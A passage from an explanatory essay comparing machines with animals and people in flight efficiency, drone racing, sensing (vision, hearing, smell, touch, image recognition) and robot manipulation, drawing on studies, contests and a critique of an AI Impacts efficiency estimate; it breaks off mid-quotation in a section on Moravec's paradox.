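In the 2020 version, the albatross did 2 to 8 times better than the best machine, the 747, on the first measure. On the second, the monarch butterfly did 3,000 to 20,000 times better than the best machine, a model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol.

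In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr without changing the other scores. Engineers now led evolution by a factor of 50 on the first measure, and evolution's lead on the second shrank to a factor of about 200.

The Zephyr's score of 111.7 can't be right as a measure of efficiency. UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* explains that a glider that loses one metre of height for every 20 it travels uses about 0.5 joules per kilogram per metre. Even with a perfect engine, such an aircraft could score no more than about 2. To score 111.7, it would need a glide ratio of nearly 1,100, and the best gliders reach only about 70.

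AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) undercounts the energy used. It lists a flight of 56,000 kilometres and 24 kilograms of batteries that hold 435 watt-hours per kilogram. Its result matches the whole distance divided by a single battery charge, although the sun recharged the batteries every day. Calculated this way, the score rises for as long as the aircraft stays up. The page also gives the flight as 26 days, which was the earlier record, but the US Army text it quotes gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days. Counting one full charge for each night lowers the score to about 1.8 kg·m/J, within the albatross's range, and the distance per unit of energy to 24 metres per kilojoule, below the model aeroplane's. This count omits the solar power that went straight to the motors by day, but it may overstate the battery energy, since the batteries may not have emptied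 every night.

AI Impacts counted the albatross's food but not the sunlight that fuels the Zephyr in the same way. Leaving out the energy that the albatross takes from the wind doesn't make the treatment equal.

The albatross's lead depends heavily on wind, however. In still air, a bird with a glide ratio of 20 and muscles that are 20 to 25 per cent efficient would score only 0.4 to 0.5, slightly below the middle of the 747's range. So the 2020 result is closer to the truth than the revision, but it mostly measures the albatross's skill at soaring. Aeroplanes probably caught up with birds in still air sometime between the Mustang of the 1940s and the 747-400 of the late 1980s, decades after passing them in speed and height.

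AI Impacts was surprised that the butterfly, the albatross and the 747 scored so similarly on the first measure. MacKay's model of flight, which Life Itself reproduces, suggests why. The thrust that a flyer needs is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2} c_d \rho A_p v^2 + \frac{(mg)^2}{2 \rho v^2 A_s}$$

The first term is ordinary drag, which grows with speed $v$, air density $\rho$, frontal area $A_p$ and the drag coefficient $c_d$. The second is the drag that comes with making lift. It shrinks with speed and with $A_s$, the cross-section of the air that the wings push down. At the best speed the two terms are equal, and the thrust is

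$$F_{\min} = m g \sqrt{\frac{c_d A_p}{A_s}}$$

The square root depends on the flyer's shape, not its size, so engineers and evolution had limited room to beat each other on this measure without taking energy from outside. Distance per unit of energy has no such limit, because it improves as the flyer gets lighter. A monarch butterfly weighs about half a gram, so its enormous lead is weak evidence of how well engineers designed the 747 to carry 400 people.

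AI Impacts calls its own study weak evidence because it chose the flyers informally and nobody had optimised any of them for these measures alone.

### What birds and insects still do better

A fully loaded 747 needs about three kilometres of runway, but a pigeon can land on a branch. To perch, a bird tilts its wings so steeply that they stall, lets the drag stop it and closes its feet at the right moment. Aeroplane pilots avoid stalls because a stalled plane loses lift and control. In 2021 engineers at Stanford University gave a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) birdlike legs that could grip a branch. Machines can therefore perch, but birds do it routinely on branches of many sizes.

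A bird's build also helps it handle gusts. A barn owl's wings pivot upwards at the shoulder when a gust hits, which keeps much of the jolt from reaching its body. Machines have made more progress with obstacles than with gusts. In 2021 researchers in Zurich flew an autonomous quadcopter through forests at up to 40 kilometres an hour.

The gap between flying machines and animals is widest at the size of an insect. Harvard's RoboBee, which weighed about 80 milligrams, flew in 2013 while powered through a wire. A larger version flew without a wire in 2019, but for less than a second and under lamps several times brighter than sunlight. In 2025 a group at MIT kept a robot of under a gram in the air for about 1,000 seconds, again on a wire. A honeybee, by contrast, flies several kilometres and comes back with nectar. Very small electric motors waste more of their energy as heat than larger ones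 do, and casing takes up much of the weight of a tiny battery, so robots this small still lack enough power for their weight and enough stored energy.

A common swift can stay in the air for ten months because it catches insects as it flies. Some wandering albatrosses cover more than 120,000 kilometres in a year and find their food in the open ocean. The Zephyr also collects energy as it flies, but it uses sunlight, which it does not have to search for.

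### Drones against human champions

Drone racing is a fairer test of agility because people and machines can fly the same aircraft. Human pilots steer by radio, using a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera. In the first autonomous race, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second. By 2019 the best system reached 9.2 metres per second, but it still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the course.

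*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first system to race drones at champion level, built at the University of Zurich with Intel. Swift works out its position by comparing the square gates in its camera images with a map of the track and combining the result with motion-sensor data. A small neural network then sets the thrust and the rate of turn. The network learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for getting closer to the next gate and keeping it in view. The researchers then recorded real flights on the track with an external motion-capture system, corrected the simulator to match and trained the network further. In the races, Swift used only onboard equipment.

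Three champions had a week to practise on the same track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Swift won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. It lost two races because it was slower and eight because it hit a gate or its opponent. The contest wasn't quite equal. Swift responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for a person, and could sense its own acceleration. The pilots had cameras that refreshed four times as often, and they could slow down when they had a safe lead and carry on after a crash.

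Independent organizers ran the April 2025 contest in Abu Dhabi and banned external tracking at every stage. A drone from Delft University of Technology won, and according to ESA (2025) this was the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning design. The drone had one camera and a motion sensor, and a network with three layers of 64 neurons sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. To make the network robust, the team randomly varied the simulated drone's properties during training.

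The course was two laps of 11 gates. The Delft drone won its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent finished. It also won the final, though the official results list no time for either finalist. The drone was much faster than two human pilots in another heat, who finished in 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. Its top speed was 28.23 metres per second, just over 100 kilometres an hour.

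Flying faster made the drone less reliable. The most dependable of the team's networks completed 88 per cent of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds, while the one that won the time trial finished five of seven. The drone once completed the course with half its images corrupted. But it could not detect other drones, and it flew into a rival in a race among four autonomous drones. It also depended on rectangular gates in known positions. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the system had no preloaded map, but Bahnam and colleagues describe using a map of the gates.

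Human pilots have since beaten autonomous drones. *On Your Own* (2025), from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, reports that the human pilot beat the institute's drone by 5.04 seconds to 5.60 in an arena without tracking equipment. In January 2026 the institute's team set the fastest autonomous lap of the second Abu Dhabi championship, 12.032 seconds, but lost a best-of-nine final to the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim by five races to four, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. The drone hit a gate in the deciding race. In Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, a researcher on the losing team said of Kim, "He fell, and he was able to recover," and added that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from other drones could also disrupt the drone's flight.

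Teams in the AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest for autonomous drones only, did not know beforehand exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that at the semi-final in California a team from Kazakhstan launched at full speed and crashed its drone into the first gate. A Czech team's drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and only then looked for the next. The Czech team came ninth of 15 and qualified for the final.

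## Sensing: from the telescope to electronic noses

By 1609 astronomers had telescopes that outdid the naked eye, almost three centuries before the first aeroplane flew, but makers of artificial noses and skin are still trying to match animals in some respects. How far ahead an instrument looks also depends on whether it only has to detect a signal or also has to recognise what the signal comes from, such as a face, an enemy aircraft or a tumour.

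### Light

A telescope collects light in proportion to the area of its main lens or mirror. The pupil opens to about 7 millimetres in the dark, so a lens ten times as wide collects 100 times as much light. Galileo used a smaller lens than that to find four moons of Jupiter in January 1610, though he still detected the light with his own eye.

Photography replaced the eye as well. The eye adds up light for only about a tenth of a second, but a photographic plate can collect it for hours. In 1883 the English amateur astronomer Andrew Common photographed the Orion Nebula with exposures of up to an hour, and the plates showed stars too faint to see through the same telescope. Plates registered only about one in a hundred of the photons (particles of light) that reached them, so their advantage came from exposure time. From the 1930s, photomultiplier tubes could register a single photon. In these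 tubes, a photon knocks an electron out of a light-sensitive surface, and a series of electrodes multiplies it into a detectable pulse of about a million electrons.

The eye is nearly as sensitive. Rod cells, the retina's receptors for dim light, respond to single photons, but for decades nobody knew whether a person could notice one. Experiments in the 1940s put the threshold at about five to seven photons. Dimmed lamps and lasers can't settle the question because they release photons at random, so a flash that averages one photon sometimes contains two. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues avoided this problem with a crystal that turns one photon into a pair. One went to a camera that could count single photons, and the other went towards the observer's eye. If the camera counted exactly one, the researchers could be almost sure that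 no more than one was heading for the eye.

Three men in their twenties sat in the dark for 35 to 40 minutes before each session and used a bite bar to keep their heads still. In every trial they heard two tones 0.8 seconds apart, chose which had come with light and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. A camera confirmed a single photon in 2,420 of 30,767 trials. The men chose correctly in 51.6 per cent of those, about 39 more correct answers than guessing would give. Guessing would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time. When the men were most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time, a result guessing would produce about once in a thousand experiments. In trials where the camera registered no photon, their confident answers were right 50.7 per cent of the time.

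The effect could hardly have been large, since Tinsley and colleagues estimated that only about 6 per cent of the photons produced a signal in the retina. An observer who noticed every such signal and guessed the rest of the time would score 53 per cent. The evidence is fairly weak, because no one man's results were significant alone and the researchers had to pool them. If the result holds up, instruments beat the eye here mainly in reliability. The camera counted single photons routinely, while the men needed six to eight practice sessions to reach their best.

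### The eye against the camera

A photomultiplier forms no picture, and daylight can damage it. Comparing sensitivity alone therefore favours the instrument, since its designers can sacrifice almost everything else for sensitivity. Skorka and Joseph (2011), in *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, compared cameras with the eye on many measures, including power consumption, field of view, sharpness, speed and noise. They scored each camera on the measure where it was furthest behind the eye, so that strengths elsewhere couldn't hide a weakness. All 24 image sensors they assessed fell short, by factors of about 40 to 30,000 (1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude). The sensors were behind mainly in how dim the light could be before they stopped working and in dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and dimmest things a sensor can capture together.

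Sensors have since improved on both. Canon (2025) announced a photon-counting sensor with a dynamic range of 156 decibels, or 7.8 orders of magnitude at 20 decibels each. Such sensors normally fail in bright light because photons arrive faster than the circuits can count them. Canon's design measures how long the first photon takes to arrive and estimates the total from that, since brighter light means a shorter wait. In a demonstration, it detected pedestrians 120 metres away in about half the light of a full moon.

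That sensor was a prototype. Canon showed another in January 2026 but announced no camera for it, according to PetaPixel's *Canon Shows Off Prototype SPAD Image Sensor* (2026). The newer chip stacks its circuits in layers somewhat like the retina's, a design that Skorka and Joseph had recommended. Phone sensors are further behind. PhotoWorkout's *Sony's First LOFIC Sensor Brings ~17 Stops of Dynamic Range to Phones* gives about 100 decibels in one exposure for a sensor that Sony intends for flagship phones.

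*Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (Goesele, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) puts the range of brightness the eye can handle at 14 orders of magnitude, while Tinsley and colleagues put it at about nine. The eye covers that range by adapting, which takes half an hour or more in the dark. In a single view, it probably covers about four orders of magnitude. A camera can also adapt by changing its exposure.

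Each pixel in an event camera works independently and reports only changes in brightness. According to *Hardware, Algorithms, and Applications of the Neuromorphic Vision Sensor* (2025), these cameras time each change to the microsecond, have a dynamic range above 120 decibels and can run on a few milliwatts.

| Measure | Human eye | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | About 1 arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), only in the central 2 degrees | 0.49 arcminutes per pixel on average, across the picture (iPhone 14 Pro) |
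| Field of view | 151 × 125 degrees | 74 × 53 degrees (same phone) |
| Dynamic range in one view | About 4 orders of magnitude | 7.8 orders (Canon prototype) |
| Timing | Flicker merges at about 60 flashes a second | Microseconds (event camera) |

A camera with a fisheye lens would beat the eye on the second row too, but it would spread the same pixels over a wider view and lose detail. Cameras can therefore win every row, but the figures come from different devices. Under Skorka and Joseph's rule, each device would still lose marks for its worst measure. Power is another difficulty. *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (2026) describes a chip that imitates some of the retina's processing, such as sharpening the contrast between a spot and its surroundings, on less than a watt. A more flexible version that runs on a graphics processor uses 100 to 1,000 times as much power.

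### Sound and vibration

The ear also works close to a physical limit. In the faintest audible tones, the air moves back and forth by about a hundredth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. Air molecules strike the eardrum at random, making noise only about ten decibels below the hearing threshold of a young person with good hearing. A much more sensitive ear would mostly pick up that noise.

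Microphones have never beaten the ear by much at detecting faint sound. The quietest laboratory models have internal noise about equal to the faintest sound a person can hear, and a phone's microphone is roughly 30 decibels noisier. Instruments have a much larger advantage in range of pitch, since they can record both ultrasound and the slow pressure waves of distant explosions.

For vibration in general, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States goes far below the ear's limit. Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space, and LIGO detects them by comparing the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms with laser light. A wave of strain $h$ changes an arm of length $L$ by

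$$\Delta L = hL$$

The first wave that LIGO detected, on 14 September 2015, had a peak strain of about $10^{-21}$, so the length of each arm changed by roughly $4 \times 10^{-18}$ metres. That is about two million times smaller than the movement of air in the faintest audible tone. To measure it, physicists had to pump the air out of the arms and hang the mirrors on pendulums that isolate them from the ground. They also compare two sites 3,000 kilometres apart to rule out local disturbances. Much of the search involves matching the data against calculated waveforms, which works best for signals whose shape physicists know.

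### Distance

Bats and engineers both measure distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. The French physicist Paul Langevin got sonar echoes from a submarine in 1918, and by the start of the Second World War British radar stations could detect aircraft more than 150 kilometres away. A big brown bat detects an insect-sized object at 3 to 5 metres. Engineers had already passed bats on range when zoologists showed, around 1940, that bats navigate by echoes.

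Range is expensive, because the pulse spreads out on the way to the target and the echo spreads out again on the way back. For a small target at distance $R$, the power that returns is

$$P_{\text{echo}} \propto \frac{P_{\text{sent}}}{R^4}$$

Doubling the range of radar takes 16 times the power, and a bat's sonar needs even more because air absorbs sound. The British radar stations sent pulses of several hundred kilowatts from steel towers about 110 metres high. A bat weighs around 15 grams, carries its whole sonar system in flight and can pick a moth out from among leaves. In laboratory tests, bats caught about ten mosquitoes a minute. Bats no longer have the advantage in precision, since lasers now measure the distance to the Moon to within a few millimetres.

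Radar also gave an early example of detection without recognition. On 7 December 1941 an American army radar in Hawaii picked up the Japanese aircraft bound for Pearl Harbor at a range of about 210 kilometres. The operators reported a large flight, but an officer who was expecting American bombers from California told them not to worry about it. Air forces made recognition easier by changing their own aircraft, fitting them with transponders that answer a radar pulse with a code, much as railway builders made hauling easier by changing the ground.

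### Smell

A dog sniffs about five times a second. Part of the air from each sniff reaches a recess at the back of the nose, which holds a few hundred million receptor cells. Each cell carries one of about 800 types of receptor. Most smells activate several types, and the dog learns which pattern goes with which smell. In tests published in 2006, two trained dogs detected amyl acetate, which smells of bananas, at one to two parts per trillion.

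A male silk moth's antenna has thousands of fine hairs that catch one substance, the female's scent. A scent molecule enters a hair through a pore, and a protein carries it to a receptor. A single molecule can trigger a nerve impulse, and about 200 impulses within a second are enough to make the moth flutter. The receptor responds to very little else, so the moth hardly needs a separate step to identify the scent. Engineers have found the antenna hard to copy. In 2020 a team at the University of Washington attached a living hawkmoth antenna to a small drone to track a scent.

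Electronic noses are closer in design to a dog's nose. They contain an array of chemical sensors with overlapping responses, and software learns which pattern goes with which smell. *eNose technologies in the detection of cancer* (Neugut and Neugut, 2026) lists typical detection limits for commercial sensors of about one part per million for the common metal-oxide type and about 0.01 parts per million for the best type. The dogs' threshold for amyl acetate was at least 5,000 times lower than the best type's limit, although the gap varies with the substance. Laboratory mass spectrometers can reach parts per trillion, but they are larger, slower and more expensive than an electronic nose.

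Cancer detection allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have tried both dogs and machines. In 2004 six dogs picked out urine from bladder cancer patients 41 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent expected by chance. In 2015 Taverna and colleagues in Milan reported that two German shepherds detected 99.3 per cent of prostate cancers from urine and correctly cleared 98.2 per cent of the controls. A six-sensor electronic nose that Taverna and colleagues tested in 2022 detected 85.2 per cent of prostate cancers and correctly cleared 79.1 per cent of the controls. But in a British double-blind trial published in 2014, dogs that had done well on familiar samples could not pick out prostate cancer in urine from new patients.

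Across 37 studies with 1,365 patients, Neugut and Neugut found that electronic noses detected 85.9 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 83.6 per cent of people without the cancer in question. Even with that accuracy, if the device screened 10,000 people and 100 of them had cancer, it would find 86 of the 100 but also give about 1,620 false alarms, so only one positive result in 20 would be correct.

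The choice of controls also affects measured accuracy. In a 2016 study that Neugut and Neugut include, an electronic nose separated ovarian cancer patients from healthy women with 89 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 59 per cent, not much better than chance, when the comparison group had benign tumours. A 2025 Dutch study detected 94 per cent of lung cancers but correctly ruled out lung cancer in only 63 per cent of people with other cancers and diseases. Not every study shows such a drop, but these results suggest that some devices detect illness in general rather than a specific disease.

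Several recent trials did not include this harder test. *Enhanced Lung Cancer Classification Accuracy via Hybrid Sensor Integration* (Ozsandikcioglu, Atasoy and Guney, 2025) reported 97.93 per cent accuracy with 22 sensors, but compared lung cancer patients with healthy people. *Breath-based lung cancer detection using an ML-driven low-cost sensor array* (Iyer, Gobinath and colleagues, 2025) used breath from only 18 patients and 28 controls, and enlarged the dataset by adding random noise to copies of the samples. A Brisbane study, *Complementary Breath Profiling Using eNose and Gas Chromatography‐Mass Spectrometry for Noninvasive Triage*, addressed the more useful problem of identifying which lung nodules are malignant. It recruited patients from 2022 to 2025, and its models did less well in validation.

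### Touch

According to *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020), the skin on the palm side of each hand has about 17,000 touch fibres. Of the four main types, two respond only while the skin is moving, and the other two also respond to steady pressure or stretch. The most common type in the hand reaches 141 fibres per square centimetre at the fingertip.

A finger's measured sensitivity depends on the test. *Water-Induced Finger Wrinkles Do Not Affect Touch Acuity or Dexterity* found that people need ridges about 1.3 millimetres wide to tell which way a grating runs when it presses on a still finger, but can feel vibrations of 0.8 micrometres at 125 cycles a second. In *Feeling Small*, Skedung, Arvidsson and colleagues (2013) found that volunteers comparing finely wrinkled surfaces could distinguish even patterns about 10 nanometres high. A moving finger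 turns texture into friction and vibration, which the skin senses much better than shape.

An artificial fingertip passed the human one on several of these measures in 2024. *Digitizing Touch with an Artificial Multimodal Fingertip* (Lambeta, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Digit 360, a soft dome with a silvered inner layer and a camera behind it that records how the layer deforms when something presses on the dome. The device can distinguish features 7 micrometres across, nearly 200 times finer than the ridges in the grating test, and it estimates forces to within about a thousandth of a newton. Microphones inside pick up vibrations of up to 10,000 cycles a second, about ten times the limit of human touch. The device has 8.3 million sensing points, while Corniani and Saal estimate that the entire human body has about 230,000 touch fibres.

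Robots still have a poor sense of touch, because even a good fingertip sensor does only a small part of what skin does. Skin covers the whole hand, bends with it and heals after a cut. The University of Cambridge's *Graphene-based ‘artificial skin’ brings human-like touch closer to robots* calls touch one of robots' major weaknesses and says that most existing sensors are too bulky, too fragile or too complex to make, or can't separate pressing from sliding forces. The Cambridge sensor, published in 2026, is a soft sheet of tiny pyramids, some of them 200 micrometres across. Four electrodes under each pyramid measure the size and direction of the force, which shows when an object starts to slip. Grippers fitted with the sensor held thin paper tubes without crushing them.

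### Recognising what a signal shows

Animals begin to sort a signal before it reaches the brain. Each human retina has about 100 million light receptors but sends its output through only about a million nerve fibres, so it discards or combines most of what the receptors register. Cameras keep nearly everything they register, and for most of their history a person had to work out what the picture showed.

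The best-known test of whether software could do that was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, programs learned from 1.2 million pictures and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. They had five guesses per picture, and an error meant that all five were wrong. The best error rate fell from about 26 per cent in 2011 to about 15 in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won. In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper from a team at Microsoft Research, reported a rate of 4.94 per cent, better than the human figure of 5.1.

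The human figure came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 pictures. A second person, who had practised less, got 12 per cent wrong. With 1,500 pictures, chance alone can easily move an error rate near 5 per cent by half a point, three times the gap between Karpathy and the network. The categories also included more than 100 breeds of dog, which few people can name. The result showed that a network could sort web photographs into a fixed list about as well as a practised person, but the Microsoft team said it did not show that machines recognised objects in general as well as people do.

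Later tests showed how much the fixed conditions had helped. In 2019 researchers at MIT published ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its back. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it. Training on broader data recovered much of that loss. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web images and their captions. Without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures, it matched the 76 per cent score of an older network that had, with one guess allowed per picture. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72 per cent and the older network 33. The general-purpose models of 2026 can describe most photographs and read the text in them, although vision is still one of their weaker areas.

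Specialist models have also become useful where an instrument detects more than people have time to interpret. Since 1895, X-ray machines have recorded what the eye can't see, but for most of that time only people could read the images. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still decided which women to call back. In results published in 2025, screening with the software found 29 per cent more cancers than the standard reading by two radiologists, with 44 per cent less reading work and no significant rise in false alarms.

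## Factory arms and the limits of robot hands, 1961 to 2022

In 1961 General Motors installed a robot arm called Unimate at a plant in Trenton, New Jersey, that made door handles, gearshift knobs and other fittings for car interiors. The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961* describes its job as unloading a die-casting press, a machine that forces molten metal into a mould. According to Assembly Magazine, the arm followed step-by-step commands stored on a magnetic drum. It couldn't see or feel, but it didn't need to, because the press opened in the same place every time and the hot casting was always in the same position.

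By 2022 about 3.9 million industrial robots were in use worldwide, most still doing jobs in which the part was always in the position specified in the program. Robots that had to pick an unfamiliar object out of a pile were much slower and clumsier than people.

### Why factory arms beat people

Engineers rate an arm by its repeatability, which is how closely it returns to a taught position. The hydraulic Unimates came back to within about 1.3 millimetres. The PUMA, an electric arm of the late 1970s, managed 0.1 millimetres, and small modern arms manage about 0.02. A person who reaches for a remembered point with closed eyes usually misses by a centimetre or more.

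An arm of length $L$ whose joint is off by a small angle $\delta\theta$ misses by

$$\delta x = L\,\delta\theta$$

The joint of a one-metre arm has to hold its angle to within 0.00005 radians, or about 0.003 degrees, to keep the error at the end of the arm below 0.05 millimetres. That takes very stiff joints and gears, which also let an arm swing a 200-kilogram load quickly without much wobble. Motors can repeat the movement all night.

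Repeatability is easier to achieve than accuracy. If a programmer sends the arm to a point calculated from a drawing, it may miss by a millimetre or more, because no arm exactly matches the dimensions in its software. Factories avoid this error by guiding the arm to each position once and recording the joint angles. They also build clamps and feeders that present every part in the same way, giving the arm a structured environment much like a railway's.

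With enough preparation of this kind, a machine can be very fast. A robot built by students at Purdue University solved a Rubik's cube in 0.103 seconds, a record that DOGOnews dates to 21 April 2025. The cube is locked in a custom case while six motors turn its sides. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 turns, so each turn took about five milliseconds. According to Popular Science's *In blink of an eye, robot sets new Rubik's cube Guinness World*, when a Mitsubishi Electric robot set the previous record of 0.305 seconds in 2024, the human record was 3.13 seconds, though the human champion also has to pick up the cube.

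### The Amazon picking contests

Amazon's warehouses offered a good test of handling without such preparation, since workers there pick thousands of different products off shelves at about 400 an hour. In 2015 the company invited research teams to build robots for a simplified version of the job. Each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 items from a shelf without human help, and the teams knew all 25 possible products in advance.

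*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that the winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. The other 25 teams picked 26 correct items between them, and half of all the teams scored nothing. The best robot handled only about 30 items an hour and failed 16 per cent of the time.

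Many of the failures were mundane. One promising robot wound its own vacuum hose around its arm because the software had no model of the hose. Others couldn't get past the lip of the shelf. The lights in the hall interfered with some cameras, and one team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the light. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which changed how it looked to a sensor.

The Berlin robot used suction instead of fingers. Suction needs only one patch of surface, whereas fingers have to press on opposite sides of an object. Suction worked on nearly everything in the set except the foam balls and a wire-mesh pencil cup. Most of the teams that Correll and colleagues surveyed agreed that robots could become widespread without human-like hands.

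Vision soon stopped being the main difficulty. The 2016 winner recognised products almost without error, in about 150 milliseconds per image, yet it picked only 9 of 12 items from the shelf in nearly 15 minutes. It did better at putting items away, stowing 11 of 12 in just over seven minutes. Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016) explain in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* that their software treated contact with anything but the target as a collision to avoid. Crowded bins often had no clear path to the target, so the robot gave up on items that a person would have reached by nudging the others aside.

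In 2017 Amazon made half of the items new to the teams, who first saw them 45 minutes before each run. The winning robot, Cartman, took 27 minutes to stow 14 of 16 items and then pick all nine of the ordered items that were available. It moved along three straight rails, like a crane, because its builders had struggled to fit a jointed arm into a shelf the year before.

*Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) reports that the eight finalists' grasp success rates ranged from 49 to 79 per cent. The robot Cartman succeeded in 63 per cent of its attempts in the final. It won because it detected its mistakes, for example by weighing each item after lifting it, and tried again. In a later 7.2-hour test, it succeeded in 72 per cent of 863 attempts. In the most common type of failure, which made up 55 per cent of the total, the robot identified the object correctly and could reach it but failed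 to grasp it. A pair of scissors accounted for 40 per cent of these failed grasps.

Cartman's speed of about 120 picks an hour was four times that of the 2015 winner and less than a third of a person's.

### Rescue robots and a hand that turned a cube

The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency held in California in June 2015, also tested robots on a variety of tasks. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant had prompted the contest. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross rubble or clear debris, and climb stairs. Remote operators could help, but the organisers interrupted and slowed their connection to imitate a disaster.

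Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. Many of the other robots fell at the door, beside the car or on the rubble, and only one got up without help. Operators' mistakes caused much of the trouble. Christopher Atkeson, whose team competed, and several colleagues were later startled that no robot had held the stair rail or steadied itself against the door frame. As in the Amazon contests, the robots avoided contact where a person would have used it.

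In 2019, OpenAI taught a robot hand with five fingers to turn a Rubik's cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network learned to move the fingers. The network trained entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Since no simulator gets contact exactly right, OpenAI kept varying the cube's size, the friction and many other properties, and widened the range as the network improved, so that the network could handle the real world as one more variation. The hand could keep working for a while even in a rubber glove or with two fingers tied together.

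With a Rubik's Cube containing sensors that reported how far each face had turned, the robot hand solved the hardest scrambles in 2 of 10 trials, and scrambles that needed about half as many steps in 6 of 10. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube or got stuck. When the system relied on cameras alone, it solved none of the hardest scrambles.

A robot hand can handle the cube quite well and still get a low score like this. The hardest scrambles required 43 successful steps, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is $p^{43}$. A hand that gets 96 per cent of its steps right would finish about one time in six. The same arithmetic applies to a robot doing a long household job, unless it can recover from errors as Cartman did.

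### Contact, slip and soft objects

A finger that moves through empty air is easy to predict. Once it touches something, the outcome depends on quantities that a camera can't measure well. The simplest case is two fingers that squeeze an object of mass $m$ from either side. Friction at each finger can support at most $\mu N$, where $N$ is the squeezing force and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. To lift the object with upward acceleration $a$, the grip has to satisfy

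$$2\mu N \ge m(g + a)$$

Holding a half-kilogram jar still takes a squeeze of about 5 newtons if the coefficient of friction, $\mu$, is 0.5, and about 12 if the jar is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2. A paper cup of the same weight might buckle before the grip was firm enough. The robot has no measurement of $\mu$ beforehand, and friction usually drops once the object starts to slide. People compensate by feeling the first tiny slips at the fingertip and tightening their grip in less than a tenth of a second.

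Stiff joints make a factory arm precise, but they also make it dangerous to anything whose position isn't known precisely, because a small error can produce a large force. The force from a position error $x$ is $kx$, where $k$ is the combined stiffness of the arm and whatever it touches. With an assumed stiffness of 300 newtons per millimetre, if a surface is one millimetre closer than expected, the arm pushes on it with 300 newtons, roughly the weight of a ten-year-old child. With a soft fingertip that reduces the combined stiffness to 1 newton per millimetre, the same error would produce a force of 1 newton.

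Contact also switches on and off abruptly. If $\phi$ is the gap between a finger and an object and $N$ is the force between them, then for rigid bodies

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad N \ge 0, \qquad \phi N = 0$$

A robot finger can push on an object only when the two are touching. Many planning methods improve a motion by making small changes and checking whether the result gets better. This often fails when the task involves contact, because while the finger is a millimetre short of a cup, small changes to its path have no effect on the cup. Each possible contact can also be open, sticking or sliding, so ten of them allow $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, combinations. Geometry rules out most of these, but a tiny error in the starting position can still decide whether a box slides or tips over.

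Soft objects add another difficulty. Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a shirt can fold in endless ways, so a simulator may track thousands of points on it. Most of the cloth is also hidden from the camera.

Amazon eventually automated part of its shelving work by simplifying how the robot makes contact with items. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has put more than 500,000 items into crowded fabric bins at about human speed. Its gripper, which is nothing like a hand, has two paddles with small conveyor belts that feed the item into the bin. A thin aluminium plank pushes the existing contents aside, and a separate machine pulls back the elastic bands across the front. Unlike the software of 2016, this system deliberately touches the other items and measures the contact forces.

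The system's designers aimed for it to handle 80 per cent of items. At the start of the line, a person still takes the products out of a jumbled container one at a time, checks each for damage and lays it on a conveyor shared by three robots. The robots took over a task that people at Amazon do more than 14 billion times a year, but a person still does the picking that the contests were about.

### Moravec's paradox

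By the time of these contests, roboticists used the name Moravec's paradox for the pattern in which tasks that are hard for people have been easy for machines, and vice versa. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when ...".

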